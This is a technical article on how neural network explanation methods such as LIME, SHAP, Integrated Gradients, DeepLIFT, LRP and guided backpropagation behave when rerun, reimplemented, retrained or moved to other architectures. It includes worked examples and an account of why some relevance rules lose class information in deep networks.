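# Reproducibility and extensibility problems in neural network interpretability methods

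## Explanation methods and the kinds of reproducibility and extension

An interpretability method, or explanation method, is a procedure for finding out why a trained neural network produces a particular output. A doctor who receives the label "pneumonia" from a network that reads chest X-rays may want to know which part of the image led to it. The method supplies a score for every pixel, a short list of influential regions, or a small model that imitates the large one. Researchers developed many of these methods by reasoning about linear models or experimenting on small networks, and users have since applied them to far larger ones. Sometimes a method does not run on the new network, or it runs but loses the properties its inventors proved for it. Results can also change when someone reruns the procedure, switches to other software or retrains the network.

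### Deep networks

A deep neural network is a function $f$ that turns an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, such as the pixel values of an image, into one or more numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. A classifier finally computes one unnormalised score, called a logit, for each class, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Training starts from random weights (random initialisation) and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the training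 examples. Two networks with the same design and data therefore end up with different weights if they start from different random seeds.

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. Backpropagation computes it for all features at once, working backwards from output to input. In a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$, the gradient is the same everywhere and the contribution of feature $i$ is $w_i x_i$. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input, and there is no equally simple formula for each feature's contribution. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed the image network VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" output fluctuated much faster than the output. They note that the number of discontinuities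 in the gradient of a deep ReLU network can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case.

### Surrogate methods

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a linear model or a decision tree, that someone fits to a network's outputs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a linear one near a single input. For an image, the software first cuts the picture into superpixels, patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. It then makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels turned grey, and runs the network on all of them. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

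$$\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z$ is an altered image and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels remain in it. $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity (Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of non-zero weights). The weights of $g$ are the attributions, the scores for how much each feature contributed to the output. Ribeiro and colleagues named two limits of the method. Superpixels cannot express some behaviour, such as a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no linear model will be faithful where the network is highly non-linear close to $x$. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random copies also make the result uncertain.

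SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Add the features one at a time in some order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function $f=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, with zero standing for "absent". Whichever feature arrives first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each receives ½. The general formula groups the orders by the set $S$ of features already present:

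$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a way round this that ties SHAP to LIME. Take LIME's regression over $M$ features, drop the penalty $\Omega$, and give each altered copy with $m$ surviving features the weight

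$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{m}\,m\,(M-m)}.$$

If the regression covers every possible copy, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP instead fits the regression to a sample of copies. LIME's own weighting, chosen by intuition, does not give Shapley values, so the two methods can disagree on the same network even with unlimited sampling.

Both of these are local surrogates. A global surrogate, such as a decision tree trained on the network's outputs instead of the true labels, imitates the network everywhere. This is harder because, as Samek and colleagues observe, a simple structure has to match the network closely on every possible input.

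### Saliency methods

A saliency map shows the attributions for an image's pixels as a heatmap. The oldest way to compute these attributions is the input gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) argued that near any given image a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient, so $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$ can rank the pixels. They used the logit as $f$ because they had found in related experiments that a class's probability can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall. Two close variants are gradient times input, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, which equals $w_ix_i$ when the model is linear, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many randomly noised copies of the input to even out its jumps.

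All three can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ its output rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at $x=1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and so is the attribution. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, the reference input that stands for "feature absent" (often a black image, though the choice affects the result):

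$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, which equals the whole change in output. Integrated Gradients always satisfies this property, called completeness: the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. Software approximates the integral with roughly 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

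Grad-CAM works on the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Bigr),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{p}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_p},$$

with $p$ running over the $Z$ positions in the map. The result is coarse, and the software enlarges it to the size of the image.

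The remaining methods use modified backpropagation: they send a score backwards through the network by rules that differ from those of the ordinary gradient. Guided backpropagation changes only the ReLU step, setting the signal to zero wherever the unit's forward input or the backward signal is negative. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, runs the network on both the input and a reference input. At each nonlinearity, its basic rule replaces the slope with the ratio of the two differences, $\Delta y/\Delta x$. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and shares it out among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each one supplied. Its $\epsilon$-rule is

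$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ the weight from $j$ to $k$, $z_k$ the total input to unit $k$, and $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. LRP is really a family, with different rules for different layers, and some of them lose information as networks get deeper. The family resemblances can also be closer than the names suggest. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that when every nonlinearity is a ReLU, the $\epsilon$-rule gives the same attributions as gradient times input.

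The modified rules carry a cost that bears directly on reproducibility. Sundararajan and colleagues define implementation invariance as the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Take

$$f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\quad f_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

$f_1$ and $f_2$ agree for every input. At $(3,1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns $(1.5,-0.5)$ on both, but DeepLIFT's basic rule assigns $(1.5,-0.5)$ on $f_1$ and $(2,-1)$ on $f_2$. The chain rule makes ordinary gradients independent of the intermediate layers used to compute a function, but it does not hold for the ratios of finite differences that DeepLIFT uses. LRP has the same defect. SmoothGrad and SHAP satisfy the requirement, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated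 Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT and LRP as invariant under their standard rules in one table and as only conditionally invariant in another, but the example above shows that DeepLIFT's basic rule is not invariant.

### Extensibility

A method is extensible if it can be applied to an architecture it was not designed for and still has the properties claimed for it there. Whether it can be applied depends on what the method requires of the network.

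| Method | What it requires of the network | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | A way to mark features "absent" |
| Input gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad | Gradients | None |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | A baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and convolutional feature maps | A chosen layer |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, with a special rule at each ReLU | ReLU nonlinearities |
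| DeepLIFT | A rule for every layer type | A reference input |
| LRP | A rule for every layer type | A network in, or convertible to, a standard sequence of layers |

A method that needs only outputs can run on a commercial model behind a web interface, but it is slow. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues measured 2.4 explanations per second for occlusion, which covers one patch of the image after another and records the drop in output. They measured 5.8 for Integrated Gradients and 204.1 for LRP, which has the strictest requirements for network structure of the three.

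A method that runs but has lost one of its properties is harder to notice than one that fails to run. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT stops giving meaningful results on recurrent networks whose units multiply two signals, as the gates of an LSTM (a network for sequences) do. They illustrate the reason with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline, the output rises by 1, but their gradient-based version of DeepLIFT gives the two inputs attributions of 1 each. These sum to 2 instead of the change in output, which violates completeness, the property DeepLIFT was built to have, and the heatmap would not reveal the error.

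An explanation method can also depend on a type of layer that seems incidental. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation and compared it with an older method, the deconvnet. The deconvnet uses a record of which position held the largest value in each small patch of a max-pooling layer, which keeps only those largest values. It failed completely on a network without max-pooling layers, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without them.

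### Four questions under one name

Researchers use "reproducibility" for at least four different comparisons between explanations. They differ in what stays the same.

| Kind of agreement | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun stability | Method, settings, software, model, input | The random seed of the explanation method |
| Implementation agreement | Method, model, input | The software |
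| Retraining stability | Method, architecture, training data, input | The random seed of training |
| Cross-architecture agreement | Method, task, input | The architecture |

Poor rerun stability counts against the explanation, because the model stays the same and the differences between runs come from the method's random sampling. Taking more samples usually reduces these differences. A plain gradient uses no random numbers, so it hardly has this problem, although graphics processors can add small variations.

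Poor agreement between implementations suggests a fault in the software or a description loose enough to permit two readings. For example, Samek and colleagues define SmoothGrad as the average of the signed gradient, but the formula in Sarpong and Commey averages the absolute value. If the gradient at a pixel is +1 in half of the noisy copies of the input and −1 in the other half, the first definition gives 0 and the second gives 1. Two libraries could each follow one of these definitions correctly and still produce different maps.

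When explanations change after a model is retrained, the explanation method may not be at fault. If one X-ray network relies on cloudiness in the lung and an equally accurate one relies on a marker that one hospital prints on its films, faithful explanations of the two should differ. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, acknowledge that explanations don't have to match across models, though they consider some robustness ideal. A mismatch is clear evidence against the method only when the networks compute the same function, which equal accuracy does not establish. How much a mismatch matters also depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer debugging a deployed model needs an accurate explanation of that model only. But someone who reads a heatmap as evidence about the disease needs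 the result to hold when the training seed changes, so instability undermines that use even if every map is faithful to its model.

Comparisons across architectures are harder to interpret because the method itself may behave differently on the two networks. Grad-CAM's resolution depends on the layer it uses. In tests by Samek and colleagues, LRP identified the pixels that mattered to the output better on VGG-16 than on the deeper ResNet-50, which they attributed to VGG-16's simpler pooling structure. A low score can therefore mean that the models use different evidence, that the method extends badly, or both.

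Disagreement between two methods does not fall under any of these headings. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues present this example and call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

Papers define reproducibility terms differently. Arun and colleagues use "repeatability" for retraining stability and "reproducibility" for cross-architecture agreement, as does an earlier paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020). Elsewhere in machine learning, the terms depend on who repeats an experiment and with what. In *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023) recommend "repeatability" for researchers repeating their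 own experiment, "reproducibility" for independent researchers using the original data and set-up, and "replicability" for new data or a changed set-up. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) adopt a scheme that distinguishes getting the same outcome from reaching the same analysis or only the same interpretation. By that standard, a study that publishes its code, data, trained weights and seeds may have a reproducible outcome even if its heatmaps change completely when someone retrains the network.

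### Measuring similarity

All four comparisons need a measure of how similar two explanations are. Three measures are common. Spearman correlation compares how the two explanations rank the features, and ranges from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images by their average brightness, contrast and the way their pixel values vary together, and equals 1 for identical images.

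Suppose the pixels A to D of a four-pixel image have attributions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one map and 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 in another. A and B swap ranks, as do C and D, so each pixel moves by one rank and the Spearman correlation is $1-\frac{6\times4}{4\times15}=0.6$. The top-2 overlap is 1 because A and B rank highest in both maps, but the top-1 overlap is 0. SSIM is also 0.6 if we treat the four pixels as a single window and ignore the small constants in its formula. Doubling every value in the second map leaves the ranking and the overlaps unchanged but lowers SSIM to about 0.38, because the brightness and contrast of the two maps no longer match.

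Readers therefore need to know how the maps were scaled to interpret an SSIM score, and the value of $k$ to interpret a top-$k$ overlap. Thresholds for agreement are also partly conventional. Arun and colleagues set their lower threshold at 0.5 because it is the midpoint between 0 and 1, not because of evidence about when two maps would lead a radiologist to the same conclusion.

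## Why some backpropagation methods lose information in deep networks

In a linear model, the product $w_ix_i$ is a sound attribution because the products and the bias add up to the output, and setting feature $i$ to zero removes exactly $w_ix_i$ from it. LRP and several related methods divide the output of every layer in the same way. On a deep network, however, some of their most popular rules produce heatmaps that depend on the image but hardly at all on the class being explained, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same.

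A two-layer linear network is enough to show how a rule can go wrong. Let $h_1=x_1+x_2$, $h_2=x_1$ and $f=h_1-h_2$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so $f=x_2$ and $x_1$ should receive no relevance. At the input $(1,1)$, LRP's $\epsilon$-rule with $\epsilon=0$ (usually written LRP-0) gives $h_1$ a relevance of 2 and $h_2$ a relevance of −1. It then correctly gives $x_1$ a total of 0 (1 from $h_1$ and −1 from $h_2$) and $x_2$ a total of 1. A rule that ignores negative contributions gives all the relevance to $h_1$ and then splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $x_1$ receives ½ even though the output does not depend on it.

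Some methods ignore negative contributions to keep relevance scores stable. If a unit receives contributions of 100 and −99, which sum to 1, LRP-0 multiplies the unit's relevance by 100 for one input and by −99 for the other. A small change in either contribution greatly changes both factors. When only positive contributions count, every factor lies between 0 and 1.

### Products of non-negative matrices

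The best-known rule of this kind is the $z^+$ rule:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_i(a_iw_{ik})^+}\,R_k,$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Other methods use it under other names. It is the same as LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$, a member of a family that multiplies the positive shares by $\alpha$ and subtracts $\beta$ times the negative ones, with $\alpha-\beta=1$. Excitation Backprop uses it too, and so does Deep Taylor Decomposition, a derivation of LRP from local approximations of the network, for every layer that follows a ReLU.

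For a given image, the rule turns each layer into a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass is a product:

$$r_0=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,v.$$

The vector $v$ holds the score of the chosen class in one position and zeros elsewhere. The matrices contain the activations, so they depend on the image, but they are the same for every class. If their product turns every $v$ towards the same direction, the class has no influence on the map.

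This is what happens as the chain grows, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved. Take a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1,A_2,\dots$ of bounded size that approaches a limit, and suppose that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other. Then the product converges to a matrix of rank 1,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}A_i=c\,\gamma^T.$$

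Multiplying a matrix of the form $c\gamma^T$ by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^Tv)$, the fixed vector $c$ times a single number. Software rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so at most the sign of that number remains visible.

The proof can be understood geometrically. The columns of a non-negative matrix all lie in the positive quadrant and span a cone there. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces columns that are non-negative combinations of the original ones, so they lie inside the cone. Under the theorem's conditions, the cone narrows at each step until only a line remains. The condition on right angles is needed because the identity matrix has no negative entries, but its columns are at right angles and multiplying by it leaves the cone unchanged.

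A real network has a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters as much as the limit. Consider the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and two classes whose starting vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

| Layers | Map for class A | Map for class B | Difference per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
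| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

The starting vectors differ by $(1,-1)$, which $A$ maps to $(0.3,-0.3)$. Each layer therefore multiplies the difference by 0.3, so after $n$ layers it is $0.3^n$ times its original size, and both maps approach $(4/7,3/7)$. A 45° rotation, by contrast, has columns of about $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(-0.71,0.71)$, and its negative entry allows it to keep perpendicular vectors perpendicular after any number of layers.

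Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with layer sizes like those of VGG-16. When the matrices were non-negative, the columns of their product converged exponentially to a single direction, reaching it to within rounding error after seven multiplications. The simulation treated every convolution as if it covered a single position. In real convolutions, relevance from distant parts of the image mixes slowly. A 1×1 filter does not mix positions, so the convergence happens separately at each one. Larger filters overlap and spread the convergence across the image, though more slowly than a dense layer, which connects every unit to every unit of the next layer.

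### Tests on trained networks

The theorem does not establish whether a trained network of ordinary depth has converged far enough to matter. Sixt and colleagues checked this on three networks. One was small, with four convolutional and two dense layers, and was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The other two, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were much larger and were trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They tested most of the modified backpropagation methods then available, using 200 validation images.

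The random-logit test uses SSIM to compare a method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. A method that explains the decision should produce different maps. One group of methods, including LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$ and guided backpropagation, gave an SSIM very close to 1. The others, such as plain gradients and DeepLIFT, scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Replacing the upper layers' weights with random ones split the methods into the same two groups. In one example on VGG-16, LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$ explained the outputs "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" for the same photograph. After both maps were scaled to the range from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was only 0.000371.

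Their other measurement, cosine similarity convergence, shows where in the network information is lost. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both downwards, and recorded the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. They used five random vectors for each image and followed 1,000 paths in total. All the methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, although LRP-$\alpha_5\beta_4$ converged less strongly on VGG-16 and gave noisy maps there. Even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the median for LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$ exceeded $1-10^{-6}$.

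Sixt and colleagues offer some reasons why users of these methods were not alarmed earlier. Nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so users can easily blame a strange heatmap on the network. Standard image datasets also tend to show one object per picture, so a map that outlines that object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain. For some purposes, the loss of information may be harmless. Researchers have used LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$ to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local low-level features are enough to predict the disease and the image contains no competing object.

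### How DeepLIFT avoids the problem

DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance in separate accounts, $r^+$ and $r^-$, but lets each feed the other. For a linear layer, the positive account follows the rule

$$r_l^+=M\odot\bigl(W_+^T\,r_{l+1}^++W_-^T\,r_{l+1}^-\bigr),$$

where $W_+$ and $W_-$ contain the positive and negative weights, and the mask $M$ selects the units whose activation is higher than on the reference input. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, and the rule for $r^-$ is the mirror image. Evidence for and against a class can therefore cancel, as the two copies of $x_1$ did in the small network above.

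To test whether this mixing makes the difference, Sixt and colleagues built a version of DeepLIFT without it, in which positive relevance passes only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The positive chain is then a product of non-negative matrices. The negative chain effectively is too, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. The altered method converged about as fast as LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$. This is better evidence than a comparison between DeepLIFT and LRP, because the two versions of DeepLIFT differ in only one feature.

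If the entry 0.4 in the matrix $A$ becomes −0.4, the two class vectors are still about 89° apart after five layers, compared with 0.3° for the original matrix. But having some negative entries does not always prevent convergence. LRP-$\alpha_2\beta_1$, a common choice, subtracts negative contributions and still converged on both ImageNet networks because the positive part dominates.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

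Guided backpropagation fails the same tests for a different reason. It discards negative backward signals, which makes its backward pass nonlinear, so the theorem about matrix products does not apply. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains what the method computes instead.

They began with a network that has learned nothing: one layer of random filters, a ReLU and one dense layer of random weights. For class $k$, the map is proportional to

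$$\sum_j D_j^T\sum_i h(V_{ij,k})\;w^{(i)}\,\mathbb{1}\bigl[w^{(i)}\!\cdot y^{(j)}>0\bigr].$$

Here $y^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th patch of the image, $w^{(i)}$ is a filter, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ keeps only the filters that respond positively to the patch. $V_{ij,k}$ is the weight connecting the response to class $k$, and $D_j^T$ puts the result back in the patch's position.

For the plain gradient, $h(V)=V$. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so they cancel on average and the map is noise, which accurately reflects a random network. Guided backpropagation uses $h(V)=\max(V,0)$, whose average is positive and identical for every class. The result for each patch is therefore the average of the filters that respond positively to it. These filters point in all directions on the patch's side of the space, so their components perpendicular to the patch cancel and their average points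 towards the patch. Putting all the patches back in place reconstructs the image, so the map looks convincing even though the network has no knowledge to explain.

The effect depends on small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand 3×3×3 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. When they used a dense layer instead, on 64×64-pixel images, 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Their analysis also explains why the deconvnet depends on max-pooling. The deconvnet omits the indicator in the formula, and without it the filters average to noise. Max-pooling usually selects positions where the filter responded positively, which restores the indicator.

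In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the input image. The first filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and higher layers remove more. What is removed does not depend on the class, but the result looks like a photograph with its background cleared, and a viewer can easily assume that what remains is the relevant evidence. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the distance between maps for two random classes was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both random and trained versions of VGG-16. In another test, Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

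RectGrad, one attempted repair, is still in dispute. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* as a method that passes a signal back through a unit only if the product of the unit's activation and gradient exceeds a threshold. They argued that this product breaks the assumptions behind the image-recovery result, and showed maps from the network Inception V4 that changed when a small alteration to the image changed the predicted class. Sixt and colleagues used the recommended threshold, which discards 98% of the units in each layer, and found that both RectGrad and guided backpropagation failed on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Their test compared maps numerically on 200 images, so it is stronger evidence than a set of examples, though the difference in networks may explain part of the disagreement.

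### Plain gradients at depth

The plain gradient is a product of matrices with both positive and negative entries, so it does not converge to one direction and remains sensitive to the class. In deep networks, however, it can change abruptly between similar inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, plotted the gradient of random ReLU networks with one input and 200 units per layer at 256 evenly spaced input values. With a single hidden layer, the curve resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring values are close, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which they are unrelated.

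The calculation behind this counts paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output whose units are all active. If half of the units in each layer are active for any given input, a path through $L$ layers is active with probability $1/2^L$. If a quarter of the units are active for both of two inputs, a path is active for both with probability $1/4^L$. Only shared paths make the two gradients similar, so their correlation is

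$$\frac{1/4^L}{1/2^L}=\frac{1}{2^L}.$$

For ten layers without skip connections, the correlation is about 0.001. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 preserve more of the similarity because their skip connections add a layer's input to its output. The correlation falls as $(3/4)^L$ with skip connections alone, and only as about $1/\sqrt L$ when the network also uses batch normalisation. At 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 for a network with both, or 0.7 if it also scales each layer's contribution to one tenth.

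These figures describe untrained networks, and the authors expect training to reduce the effect. The proof also assumes dense layers and pairs of inputs that share only half of their active units, whereas two nearly identical photographs share far more. $1/2^L$ therefore does not predict how noisy the gradient of a trained VGG-16 will be, although experiments with untrained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern of decay with depth.

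*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) measures this more directly on that network. It added noise too faint to see, with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$, to 40 photographs. The class score barely changed, but the noise switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs on or off and changed which value won in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The LRP-0 map, which on this network equals gradient times input, changed by 1.5%, while the $z^+$ map changed by 0.06%. The LRP-0 change would not mislead anyone by itself, but it is 25 times as large as the $z^+$ change.

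A simpler explanation for some of the noise in gradient maps may be that networks do not filter out every irrelevant feature. Kim and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 after pasting the same random 10×10 patch into the corner of every training image. The patch carried no information about the class, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.6% to 73.1%. But the gradient at the patch was not zero, so the network had not learned to filter it out. Small irrelevant gradients in the upper layers can grow as backpropagation multiplies them on the way toward the input.

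### Different rules at different depths

LRP-0 therefore responds to the class but is unstable, and the $z^+$ rule gains stability by losing most of this response. LRP's developers met both problems in practice. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that LRP-$\alpha_2\beta_1$ worked well on CaffeNet but that LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. For the deeper network, they thus moved towards the rule that converges fastest. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that LRP avoids shattered gradients because it does not use gradients, but this cannot be true of LRP-0 on a ReLU network, where it gives the same result as a gradient-based computation.

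Their remedy is a composite, which uses LRP-0 or the $\epsilon$-rule near the output and more stable rules further down. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give a detailed recipe for VGG-16 that relies on the $\gamma$-rule, which replaces each weight $w$ in LRP-0 with $w+\gamma w^+$. With $\gamma=0$ this is LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the $z^+$ rule. Simpler composites appear in a geoscience paper, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), and in a speech paper, *How Does a Deep Neural Network Look at Lexical Stress* (2025). *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) does not use these composites and instead applies the $z^+$ rule to every layer except the first.

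| Source | Nearest the input | Other convolutional layers | Dense layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A rule that accounts for the range of pixel values | $\gamma$-rule, with $\gamma$ decaying from 1.0 to 0.01 | LRP-0 |
| *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* | Equal shares to all inputs, in one variant | LRP-$\alpha\beta$ | LRP-0 |
| *How Does a Deep Neural Network Look at Lexical Stress* | Relevance passes through two layers unchanged | LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$ | $\epsilon$-rule |
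| *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* | A rule that accounts for the range of pixel values | $z^+$ | $z^+$ |

Sarpong and Commey describe composites as more faithful in practice than any single rule. However, the matrix argument suggests that composites only partly restore sensitivity to the class. Signed matrices in the dense layers produce a different vector for each class at the top of the convolutional layers, but the non-negative matrices below shrink these differences again.

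Sixt and colleagues tested two composites, which used LRP-0 in the dense layers and either LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$ or LRP-$\alpha_2\beta_1$ in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomising the upper layers brightened some regions of the maps and dimmed others, but the details within each region stayed the same. A user could rely on such a map to see roughly where the evidence for a class lies, but not which edges or textures the class score depends on. On ResNet-50, the composites did not solve the problem at all. That network has a single dense layer, and an averaging step below it sends the same vector to every position of a 7×7 grid, so the choice of class cannot favour one region over another at that point. A few 3×3 filters then cover most of the grid and mix the remaining information. The test did not include the $\gamma$-rule. For moderate $\gamma$, its matrices contain negative entries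 and the theorem does not apply, so the recipe of Binder and colleagues might do better.

Binder and colleagues also defend LRP by pointing out that if the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, that pixel cannot affect the output, so faithful maps for different classes should share their blank areas. An SSIM of 0 between two classes is therefore not a sensible target, but this argument does not explain maps that agree everywhere. In further support of LRP, they hid parts of images behind blurred patches and found that several LRP variants and guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output substantially better than gradient methods did.

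Gibaru and Nyiri show how both sides can be right about the same network. For each of 50 photographs, they measured the Spearman correlation between VGG-16's absolute maps for the two highest-scoring classes. They also scored faithfulness on 200 photographs by blurring patches from most to least relevant, then in reverse order, and measuring the area between the two output curves.

| Rule, used in every layer | Correlation between the top two classes | Faithfulness score |
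|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.76 | 0.053 |
| $z^+$ | 1.00 | 0.431 |
| $\alpha=2,\ \beta=1$, adjusted to conserve relevance | 1.00 | 0.431 |
| Random map | not measured | −0.001 |

The two rules that score best on faithfulness rank the pixels almost identically for both classes. The top two classes for a photograph may well resemble each other, which would raise the correlation, but the correlation for LRP-0 was only 0.76 on the same pairs. According to the paper, the faithfulness score rewards maps that cover the object. When a photograph shows a single object, blurring the object lowers the predicted class's score whether or not the map depends on that class. A high faithfulness score on such images is therefore poor evidence that a method can tell two classes apart.

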